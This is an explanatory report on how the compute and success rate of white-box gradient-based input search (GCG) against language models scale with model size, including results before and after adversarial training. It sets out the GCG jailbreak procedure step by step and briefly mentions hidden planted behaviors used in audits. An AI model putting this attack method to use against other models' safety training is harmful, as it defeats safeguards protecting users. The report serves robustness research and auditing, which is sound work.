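# How the cost and success of white-box input search scale with model size

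## How white-box input search works and how its cost is counted

White-box input search uses a language model's internal numbers to find inputs that make the model misbehave. Anyone who has those numbers can calculate how a small change to a text would shift the model's output. Repeating the calculation many times can lead to a text that produces unwanted behavior, such as a harmful answer from a chatbot or a wrong verdict from a spam filter. Attackers use the search to break models, while developers and outside auditors use it to find the failures first, and often to train the model to avoid them. Both training and searching take more computation as models get larger. If the computation needed for searching grows faster, a company could eventually build a model that it lacks the computing power to check.

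### Why developers search

A model's good behavior on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how it will behave on rare ones. In an experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions only 0.1% of the time. But when the researchers added a coding-themed system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model sometimes gave misaligned answers to two of the same eight questions.

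*AuditBench* (2026) supplies cases of this kind for auditors to practice on. It consists of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattery, show up in many replies, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in particular contexts. The builders of such a test know which behaviors they planted, but a developer with a new model has to search for any hidden behaviors it has.

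Search is also the first step in adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on inputs that a search has found so that it stops misbehaving on them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that runs in rounds. In each round, a search attacks a random sample of the training examples, the attacked examples go into a pool, and the model trains on a mixture of that pool and clean data. Failures that no search has found are not in the pool. The model may still improve on them by generalizing from similar cases, but the developer can't count on that without searching again.

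### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern model has billions of them. In a forward pass, the model runs the tokens through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to produce vectors of numbers called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. A backward pass starts from some measure of the output and works back toward the input, computing a gradient for each number along the way. The gradient is the rate at which the measure would change if that number changed slightly.

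White-box access means having a model's weights, and therefore being able to compute its activations and gradients. A customer of a commercial chatbot has black-box access and sees only the input and output text.

An attacker of an image classifier can follow the gradient directly by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted gradually in this way, and early automatic searches over text did poorly against chat models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more successful method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG is still the reference point. *Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms designed by AI agents, reports more than 30 methods derived from it. GCG changes only the text, whereas some other searches alter the model's activations.

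GCG leaves the user's request as it stands and adds a suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments, which starts as filler. The aim is to make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening that accepts the request, because a model that has begun to comply usually goes on. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that opening:

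loss = −log p(chosen opening | request + suffix)

One step then goes as follows.

1. The program runs the model forward and backward once on the request with the current suffix. It writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient on that vector estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would change if that token took the place of the current one.
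2. For each of the 20 positions, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss. That makes 5,120 possible single-token swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random and runs a forward pass on each, which gives the exact loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

Step 3 is necessary because a gradient estimates the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The gradient is therefore used only to shortlist swaps, which are then tested with forward passes. Testing every possible swap would take at least 20 × 30,000 = 600,000 forward passes per step, over a thousand times the 512 needed with a shortlist. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so a full search tries 256,000 of the more than 10⁸⁹ possible suffixes.

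Small changes to the search algorithm can greatly affect its success rate. AutoPrompt, an older method, closely resembles GCG, but at each step it chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. With the same batch size and 500 steps each, GCG made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, while AutoPrompt succeeded in 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded in 57 cases and AutoPrompt in 3. A low success rate therefore always depends partly on the search algorithm, and a model that looks robust against one algorithm may fail against another that uses no more computation.

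### Counting the operations

Search and training are both measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for this unit because a FLOP count does not depend on the chip, software or batching, each of which can change the running time by orders of magnitude. The count also puts very different attacks on one scale and can be converted into a price or an energy bill with a conversion factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues concede that it ignores memory bandwidth, latency and how well the work divides among processors.

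The counting rules go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N parameters therefore spends about 2N FLOPs on each token, and a text of L tokens costs 2NL. A backward pass costs about twice as much. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the reason: it has to compute gradients both for the weights and for the inputs to each layer, and each of these is about as much work as the forward pass. Training does one forward and one backward pass on every token, which makes 6N per token. Pretraining on D tokens costs

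training compute ≈ 6ND.

This leaves out any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

N here should count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, already counted parameters this way. The distinction has become important with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, according to the research group Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter*.

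The rules also leave out attention, the part of the computation in which each token draws on the others, which is safe only for short texts. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction L/(12d) to the compute for a forward pass, where L is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the model's activation vectors. At a width of 4,096, common for a model of about 7 billion parameters, attention adds 0.2% for a text of 100 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens it takes twice as much compute as everything else together. A search over the long inputs that AI agents work with would therefore take far more compute than the rules predict.

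For GCG, let B be the number of trial candidates in a step and b an allowance for the gradient, measured in forward passes. One step costs

(B + b) × 2NL.

Ehghaghi and colleagues use this formula with b = 3, and in their experiments L averaged about 80 to 120 tokens. They count 2 for the backward pass and 1 for GCG's extra bookkeeping. This is probably too high, because a search doesn't need gradients for the weights, and a forward pass plus the input half of a backward pass comes to about 2. With 512 candidates, nearly all the compute goes into trying candidates, so changing b by one changes the total by only 0.2%.

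Checking whether an attack has worked adds a smaller amount of compute. After each step, Ehghaghi and colleagues have the target write a reply and a second model, with 8 billion parameters, judge it. By their formula, a step with 128 candidates against a 7-billion-parameter target takes about 180 TFLOPs for the candidates and gradient, 4 for the reply and 32 for the judge. The judge's compute stays the same however large the target is, so its share of the total shrinks as targets grow. All the candidates share the request that comes before the suffix, so a program can reduce compute by storing the target's computation on that part and reusing it. Howe and colleagues found that the search took significantly more compute when the optimized tokens were at the front of the prompt, where storing helps much less.

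### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that larger models are harder to attack can mean three different things, and an experiment may support one while refuting another.

Each search step takes more compute on a larger model, even if that model is no more robust than a smaller one. Under the 2NL rule, the same step takes ten times the FLOPs on a model with ten times the parameters.

A larger model may also need more steps, T, before the search succeeds, and only experiments can show whether it does. Success rates reported at one fixed budget can hide the difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models that receive the same improper request, where one complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, though the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

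The success rate may instead level off, so that the search fails on some inputs however long it runs. This would be the most valuable kind of robustness for a defender, but it is the hardest to establish, because no experiment runs forever and a flat curve looks much like one that is rising slowly. Reporting conventions can make the two even harder to tell apart. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost of reaching 50% success as infinite whenever a search fails to get there within its budget. Their budget was ten steps, compared with 500 in GCG's original setting, so an "infinite" cost in their results means only that ten steps were not enough.

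### Search as a share of training

A bill in FLOPs means little until one knows what the payer can afford, and for a developer the natural comparison is the cost of training the model in the first place. Howe and colleagues plot attack compute this way, as a fraction of pretraining, so that they can compare models of different sizes fairly. For one input, the cost of T steps of GCG divided by the cost of training is

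search-to-training ratio = T × (B + b) × 2NL / (6ND) = T(B + b)L / (3D).

The parameter count N cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A larger model increases the compute for each search step and each training token by the same factor. The ratio therefore depends only on the number of search steps, the batch size, the text length and the number of training tokens.

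With the original settings of 500 steps and 512 candidates, an allowance of 3 and a text of 100 tokens, the numerator is 500 × 515 × 100, or about 26 million. The Pythia models, a family of open research models, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so one search on any of them takes about 3×10⁻⁵ of its pretraining compute, or one part in 35,000. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which lowers the ratio to about 5×10⁻⁷, or one part in two million. Howe and colleagues, however, estimate 18 trillion tokens for only the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 10.5 trillion for the rest, which would put the ratio for the larger models at 8×10⁻⁷.

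The table applies the same 500-step search to five models. The parameter and token counts come from Howe and colleagues for Pythia and from Epoch AI for the other models. The compute figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Search compute, one input (FLOPs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2×10²² | 6×10¹⁷ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
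| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10²³ | 3.6×10¹⁸ | 6×10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8×10²⁴ | 3.7×10¹⁸ | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10²⁵ | 2.1×10¹⁹ | 6×10⁻⁷ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10²⁴ | 1.6×10¹⁸ | 6×10⁻⁷ |

These amounts of compute are realistic. *Claudini* limits each attack to 10¹⁷ FLOPs on an 8-billion-parameter model and 10¹⁸ on a 70-billion-parameter model, about a quarter of what the formula gives for 500 steps at those sizes.

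Chinchilla and Qwen2.5-72B are nearly the same size, so a search takes nearly the same compute on both. As a share of training compute, however, it differs by a factor of 13, because the two models were trained on different amounts of data. How the share changes with model size therefore depends on how much data developers add as they make models larger. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that, to make the best use of a compute budget, developers should double the training tokens whenever they double the parameters. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule they tested with Chinchilla. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio lower, at 10 to 12, but finds no trend in it as compute grows, which matters more here than the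 exact ratio.

Suppose then that D = rN, with r constant. The ratio becomes

T(B + b)L / (3rN),

and N is back, this time only below the line. Doubling the model doubles the cost of a search with a fixed number of steps and quadruples the cost of training, so the search's share halves. A hundredfold increase in training compute makes the search ten times as expensive and cuts its share to a tenth. The direction does not depend on the exact rule. The older recipe of Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into model size and let data grow only as the 0.27 power of compute. Under it the same hundredfold increase still cuts the share, by a factor of about 3.5.

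Actual training runs depart from the rule, mostly by using more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers often train small models far past the compute-optimal point because small models are cheap to run afterwards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Within a single family, however, the amount of data often barely changes with model size. Llama 3-70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion, so a fixed search is almost the same share of training compute for both. Most experiments compare sizes within one family, so they will tend to show a flat share where a comparison across generations would show a falling one.

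These calculations assume a fixed number of search steps, T, but T may not stay fixed as models grow. For search to use the same fraction of training compute, T would have to grow as fast as the training data. If the data grew 60-fold, from 300 billion to 18 trillion tokens, a 500-step search would have to grow to 30,000 steps. If T grows more slowly than the data, search compute shrinks relative to training compute even as it rises in absolute terms. If T grows faster, search eventually uses more compute than training.

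The ratio also counts the search for only one input. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, a developer could run about two million such searches before using as much compute as pretraining did; for one trained on 300 billion, about 35,000. Sometimes one search finds an input that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix for each of two models on 25 harmful requests at once, which took up to 25 times as much compute per step as a single request. On 100 new requests, the Llama-2-7B-Chat suffix worked on its model 84% of the time, and the Vicuna-7B suffix worked on its model 98% of the time. But adversarial training needs new inputs in every round, and a failure that occurs only in a few unusual contexts may take many attempts to find.

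Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the number of steps grows with model size and, if so, whether it grows faster or slower than the amount of training data. They are also needed to find out how many inputs a developer must search before the model is safe to rely on.

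## Classifiers of 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters before safety training

Howe and colleagues attacked models across a 1,500-fold range of sizes to find out whether larger models take more search steps to break. They tested the models before adversarial training and again afterward. The first tests isolate the effect of size, which depends heavily on the task.

### Models, tasks and attacks

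The ten Pythia models are well suited to comparing sizes because they have similar architectures and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens by the same procedure, so they differ in little besides size. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer with a small one that chooses between two labels. This removes some parameters, so the model with a nominal 14 million has 7.6 million as a classifier, and the 12-billion model has 11.6 billion. They then fine-tuned each model for three passes over 20,000 labeled examples of a task. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the largest size they had the resources to test.

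For each of the six classification tasks, the table gives the worst-case accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack, and the number of GCG steps used to compare model sizes.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy, 7.6M | Accuracy, 11.6B | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
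| PasswordMatch | whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | in which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | in which of two conversations a chatbot is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, consists of harmful questions given to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training. An attack on this task succeeds if GPT-4o classifies the target's response as answering the question.

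Classifiers allow a fairer comparison across model sizes than chatbots do, for two reasons. First, success is easy to define because a label is either right or wrong, so no judge has to interpret a reply. The added tokens should not change the correct label, since an email that sells insurance is still spam with ten stray tokens at the end. Two of the tasks guarantee this by design, and the researchers checked a random sample from the others by hand. Second, even tiny models can do most of these tasks, whereas a 7.6-million-parameter chatbot would have few refusals for an attack to break. On StrongREJECT, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused only 56% of the harmful questions before any attack, compared with 98% for the 14-billion model, and only the models of 3 billion parameters and up passed 90%.

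Howe and colleagues count only the cases that a model got right before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. This works well for Spam, where every model starts with nearly the same set of correct answers. It works less well for Helpful and Harmless, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy and no model reached 75%. Many of the correct answers there are probably near-guesses that a weak attack can reverse, which may be why two steps of search were enough to produce usable success rates.

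The main attack was GCG with a suffix of 10 tokens and 128 candidates per step. It ran separately on each input and minimized the loss on the wrong label instead of on the opening of a reply. The two comparison attacks are black-box. RandomToken replaces all ten suffix tokens with random ones, tests the result, and tries again up to 1,280 times. GCG tests the same number of candidates in ten steps, but uses a gradient to choose them. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step, it extends each of the seven best partial suffixes in seven ways and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49. A small separate model proposes the extensions, so the target model only scores them.

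The GCG runs in the size comparison were very short. Ten steps of 128 candidates take about 1,310 forward passes by the GCG cost formula, roughly 1/200 of the number for the original setting of 500 steps and 512 candidates. The researchers chose the number of steps for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, where differences between models disappear. Success rates can therefore be compared across model sizes within a task, but not between tasks such as Spam and WordLength.

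### Success rates at a fixed number of steps

Size greatly improved robustness on IMDB. Ten steps of GCG flipped almost 100% of the 7.6-million-parameter Pythia model's correct answers, but fewer than 20% of the 12-billion-parameter model's.

On Spam, the search succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Pythia models were often more robust than smaller ones, but a developer could not have relied on that for a new task.

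The effect of size was even less clear in the Qwen2.5 classifiers. Size seemed to help somewhat on IMDB and Harmless, did not help on Spam, and had no obvious effect on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. This is partly because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data, a very large set that includes much text written by larger models, also contributed. They did not test this, and the Pythia results can't be used to check it because all the Pythia models were trained on the same data.

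Some of the irregularity is chance. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the same project, tried to measure how much. Each Pythia size had only one pretraining run, so in place of models trained separately from scratch, they used snapshots from the last 3% of pretraining and fine-tuned each one separately. Although snapshots of the same model had almost identical training, attacks succeeded against them at widely different rates. This variation, together with that from the random seeds for fine-tuning and the attack, could outweigh the effect of a twofold difference in size, and sometimes a tenfold one. Their explanation is that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on clean data, only some of which also hold up under attack.

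This weakens the evidence in both directions. The rise on Spam between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters could partly reflect an unusual pretraining run at either size. The 2025 experiments repeat each classification result with at least three random seeds, but these repeats don't measure how results would vary between pretraining runs. The fall on IMDB is much harder to attribute to chance, because it goes from almost every case to fewer than one in five over a 1,500-fold range of sizes.

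The short runs are another reason for caution, because models can look more robust than they are when the search budget is small, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) warn in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Their attacks ran for up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates per step. The targets included reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and an attack succeeded if it made a rejected answer score higher than the preferred one. Among reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, robustness did not necessarily rise with size. The use of only two or ten attack steps therefore doesn't fully explain the irregular pattern.

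On StrongREJECT, unlike the other tasks, the success rate of GCG fell steadily as the Qwen2.5 chat models got larger. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found larger Qwen2.5 chat models more resistant to GCG. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, because in their later experiments larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to become robust. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the chat task differs from the others in more than safety training, and a version without that training would have few refusals to attack. Counting only initially correct cases also affects the comparison, because it drops the 44% of questions that the smallest model answered without any attack and keeps the ones it was most inclined to refuse. If anything, this makes the smallest model look more robust than it is, so size may help more on this task than the results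 show.

### From success rates to a curve

Howe and colleagues also ran GCG for up to about 128 steps and recorded how the success rate rose along the way, because a success rate after two or ten steps doesn't show how much more search it would take to break the remaining cases. These results were much more regular, with the success rate rising smoothly with compute for every model family, size and attack.

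According to the paper, larger Pythia models consistently needed more attack steps to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. "Consistently" is too strong for Spam, where ten steps broke the 6.7-billion-parameter model more often than the 124-million-parameter one. Larger models always took more FLOPs to attack, largely because each step requires more compute on a larger model.

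To describe the rise, the researchers use the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. A success rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. When they plot the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of the search compute, the points lie close enough to a straight line for them to fit one to each model:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the attack success rate, C is the search compute per input, a is the slope, and b is the intercept. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal 10ᵇCᵃ, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ.

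If a search succeeds 1% of the time and the slope is 1, ten times the compute raises the odds from 1/99 to 10/99, a success rate of about 9%. If the slope is 0.5, the odds rise only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the success rate reaches about 3%. Another tenfold increase in compute raises the success rate to 50% with a slope of 1 and to 9% with a slope of 0.5.

While success is rare, the success rate p is approximately 10ᵇCᵃ, so it grows as a power of compute C. Once success is common, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to C⁻ᵃ. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

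Because the search attacks each input separately, the curve also shows how much the inputs differ in difficulty. The search succeeds on half of them at a compute of 10^(−b/a). Going from the easiest 1% of inputs to half of them takes 99 times the compute at a slope of 1, and 99², or about 9,800 times, at a slope of 0.5. A shallow slope therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can choose among many inputs and needs only one failure, but it matters much more to a developer who wants to know how most inputs could fail.

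Whenever the slope is positive, the formula implies that a finite amount of compute is enough to reach any success rate below 100%. This is an assumption of the curve, and runs of 128 steps can't confirm it. Some inputs might resist every ten-token suffix, and the fitted line would still predict that enough compute breaks them.

### How the slope changes with size

A shallower slope means that each extra unit of search achieves less against a model. To test whether larger models have shallower slopes, Howe and colleagues fitted a second line to the models' slopes against the logarithm of model size. The table gives the results, from their figures. A negative number means that the slope falls as models grow. R² is the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1.

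| Models | Attack | Task | Change in slope for each tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | GCG | IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia | GCG | Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Pythia | GCG | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia | GCG | PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia | GCG | WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia | BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
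| Pythia | BEAST | Harmless | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Harmless | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.47 |

On IMDB, if one model has a slope of 1, the line predicts a slope of 0.58 for a model ten times its size. Going from 1% to 50% success would then require multiplying compute by about 2,800 for the larger model and by 99 for the smaller one.

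Model size explains the variation well only on IMDB and Helpful, and on Helpful the models were not much better than chance to begin with. Size explains almost none of the variation on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models "often" have better slopes, which is fair for the table as a whole, since eight of the twelve numbers are negative. However, several of those eight are too weak to support a forecast.

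The Qwen2.5 rows are weaker evidence still, because each line is fitted to only four or five models. GCG and BEAST give opposite signs on both tasks. The researchers warn that the fit for GCG on Harmless can mislead, because the larger models appear to scale better in the plot although the fitted line indicates the opposite.

### Dividing by pretraining compute

Howe and colleagues mostly plot search compute as a share of pretraining compute, so that a larger model doesn't look more robust than it is just because each search step takes more compute. Within one model, this divides search compute by a constant, which shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. The choice therefore doesn't affect the slopes in the table, but it does affect any comparison of how much search two models can withstand.

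A given share of pretraining compute corresponds to the same number of search steps for every Pythia model, because all the models were trained on the same amount of data. On Spam, a search using one millionth of pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. That is about 1.4×10¹³ FLOPs for the smallest model and 2.1×10¹⁶ for the largest, or 1,500 times as much, a difference the plot does not show.

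The researchers used this fixed relation to correct an error. Their code sometimes undercounted FLOPs when it ran on several graphics processors, which affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model. For the main Spam plot, they scaled up that model's compute until the same number of steps took the same share of pretraining compute as at the other sizes. This correction is reasonable, but the horizontal position of the largest model's curve therefore comes from the compute formula rather than an independent measurement. The error did not affect the success rates or the number of steps.

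For Qwen2.5, the share depends on guesses about training data. Howe and colleagues based their token estimates on the previous generation, Qwen2, whose smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and whose larger models were trained on 7 trillion. They kept that ratio and assigned the full 18 trillion tokens reported for Qwen2.5 to its smallest model. Under these estimates, the same number of attack steps is 1.7 times as large a share of training for the larger models as for the smallest, so the larger models would look harder to attack even if every size needed the same number of steps. The step counts are in fact close to equal across sizes. If every size was trained on 18 trillion tokens, this 1.7-fold difference would disappear.

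The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of data, so their results also don't show what happens when developers add training data as models grow. The smallest model saw about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Under the compute-optimal rule of about 20, the 14-million-parameter model would have trained on 280 million tokens and the 12-billion model on 240 billion. A search with a fixed number of steps would then use a share of training compute about 860 times smaller for the large model than for the small one. For the shares to be equal, the search would have to need 860 times as many steps on the large model. The runs lasted only about 128 steps, so the number needed to reach a given success rate can't have differed that much between two models that both reached it. If those step counts stayed the same with less training data, search would have taken a falling share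 of training compute as models grew, even on IMDB, where size helped most. The counts might change, since a small model trained on a thousandth of the data would be a different model, and nobody has measured its robustness.

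## The same classifiers after adversarial training

Howe and colleagues had fine-tuned the classifiers only on clean text. They then trained the classifiers on attacked examples and repeated the input search, to measure how quickly adding compute for defense raises the compute needed for attack. Their 2025 paper concludes that attackers had the advantage at every size tested, but that defenders might gain it with much larger models. An earlier version, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), suggested that adversarial training alone would not be enough even at larger scales.

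### The training loop

In each round, the program attacks 200 training examples with GCG and adds them to the pool of attacked examples. It then trains the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest clean. Finally, it saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, for later tests.

The first round therefore trains on 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones, and each round from the fourth onward uses 800 attacked examples and 200 clean ones. Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the program weights its selection toward recent ones and those with the highest loss.

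The searches get longer as training goes on, from 8 GCG steps per example to 64. Howe and colleagues found that a search of fixed length could soon barely fool the model, which would have left little new to train on. Each round takes more compute on a larger model, so they ran fewer rounds on larger models to keep total compute similar. The smallest models had 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters had 8, and the largest had 5.

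Search takes about 99% of the first round's compute and a larger share of every later round's. Each search step uses 128 forward passes to test candidates, plus the equivalent of 3 for the gradient. Attacking 200 texts of L tokens for 8 steps therefore takes 200 × 8 × 131 × 2NL FLOPs, or about 420,000NL, while training on 1,000 examples takes 6,000NL.

### Large gains in a few rounds

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The models also remained robust to searches of up to 128 steps, twice as long as the longest search used in training. Accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved.

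Howe and colleagues report that, on Spam, adversarial training using 0.001% of pretraining compute cut the success rate of a search using one millionth of pretraining compute from about half to less than 10%. The 0.001% looks too low. Even if the emails averaged only 100 tokens, the searches in a single round would take about 0.002% of pretraining compute by the GCG formula, although a program that reused the computation for the start of each email would need less. Either way, adversarial training took far less compute than pretraining.

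Adversarial training also takes far less compute than making the model bigger. In the 2024 version, increasing model size and pretraining compute roughly thirtyfold cut the success rate of a short search on IMDB from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training that used less than 2% of pretraining compute cut the success rate of a much longer search from 95% to 2%.

Adversarial training did not make any of the models immune. The attack success rate still rose smoothly when Howe and colleagues increased the search compute, as it had along the log-odds curve before the training. The training shifted the curve, so an attacker needed more compute to reach the same success rate. On Spam it also made the curve shallower, so each further increase in compute raised the success rate less than it had before the training.

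### Fewer examples but more FLOPs

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust. In the 2024 version, after five rounds of adversarial training, a 12-step search on Spam succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% against the three largest. But larger models used more compute to reach the same robustness, because attacking and training on each example takes more compute.

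*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured both effects by reanalyzing the training runs that Howe and colleagues released. The data cover eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale publicly registered the method before looking at any results. For each run, the analysis adds up the compute for searching and training until a 128-step GCG search succeeds in at most 10% of cases. The success rate must also be at most 10% at the next tested checkpoint, and accuracy on clean text must stay within two points of its starting value.

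On Spam, the number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42 and the compute rose as N^0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 38% as many examples, but each took about ten times as much compute, so total compute rose fourfold. Pretraining compute rises tenfold, so adversarial training compute fell as a share of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

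The table gives Canale's exponents for the four tasks. The last two columns follow from them.

| Task | Exponent of defense compute (95% interval) | Compute for a model ten times larger | Share of pretraining for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times | 0.40 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times | 0.22 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times | 0.25 times |
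| WordLength | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times | 0.31 times |

All four exponents lie between 0 and 1, which reconciles Howe and colleagues' statement that scale worsens compute efficiency with Canale's conclusion that scaling helps. The first is about total FLOPs, and the second is about FLOPs relative to pretraining.

Part of the trend may come from the training schedule. Search length rises from 8 to 64 steps over however many rounds a model gets. By the end of the fifth round, a large model with 5 rounds has trained on 64-step attacks, while a small model with 60 rounds has trained only on attacks of up to 13 steps. The larger model has therefore trained on harder examples at an equal number of examples, which Canale thinks probably inflates the measured cost for small models. The four smallest models shared one schedule, and their exponent on Spam was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37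 to 0.87. The schedule therefore does not fully explain the falling share, at least at those sizes, but the largest of the four has only 124 million parameters. Nobody has separated the effects of size and schedule among the larger models.

### Attacks unlike those in training

A developer can't know what an attacker will try, so it matters whether a model has learned to resist attacks in general or only ten strange tokens at the end of a text. Howe and colleagues tested this by moving the tokens. In one test, GCG inserted them 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples, such as the email to be classified.

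Training on suffixes protected larger models better against the moved string. In the 2024 version, their robustness to it kept improving as training continued, while the smallest IMDB model became less robust. The benefit also depended on how difficult the task was. Training helped even the smallest models on Spam, but it did not help the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Harmless. Howe and colleagues think larger models probably learn representations that are more useful for resisting different kinds of attack.

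However, no model size reliably resisted the attack string when it was placed at the start of the prompt. Both tests use the same search algorithm and number of tokens, so this is a mild change compared with what a real attacker could try. Larger size helped against a string near the position seen in training, but it did not make the models resistant to strings wherever they appeared in the text.

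Training on a weaker search helped much less. Howe and colleagues trained a separate set of models on RandomToken attacks, which use random suffixes, and then attacked them with GCG. In Canale's reanalysis of those runs, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% at every model size on all four tasks, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Small models gained more from this training than large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, such as the presence of an odd suffix, which they can learn from random strings. The experiment can't show whether the training helped less because RandomToken is a different kind of attack or only because it is a weak one.

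### The offense-defense plot

Howe and colleagues plot the compute needed to attack a model against the compute used to defend it. The horizontal axis shows the compute used for adversarial training so far, including the searches run during training. The vertical axis shows the compute GCG then needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. Both are shares of the model's pretraining compute, plotted on logarithmic scales. Each model's points, one per checkpoint, rise to the right as training increases the compute an attack needs.

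If the trail is roughly straight, it follows the formula

attack share = k × (defense share)ˢ

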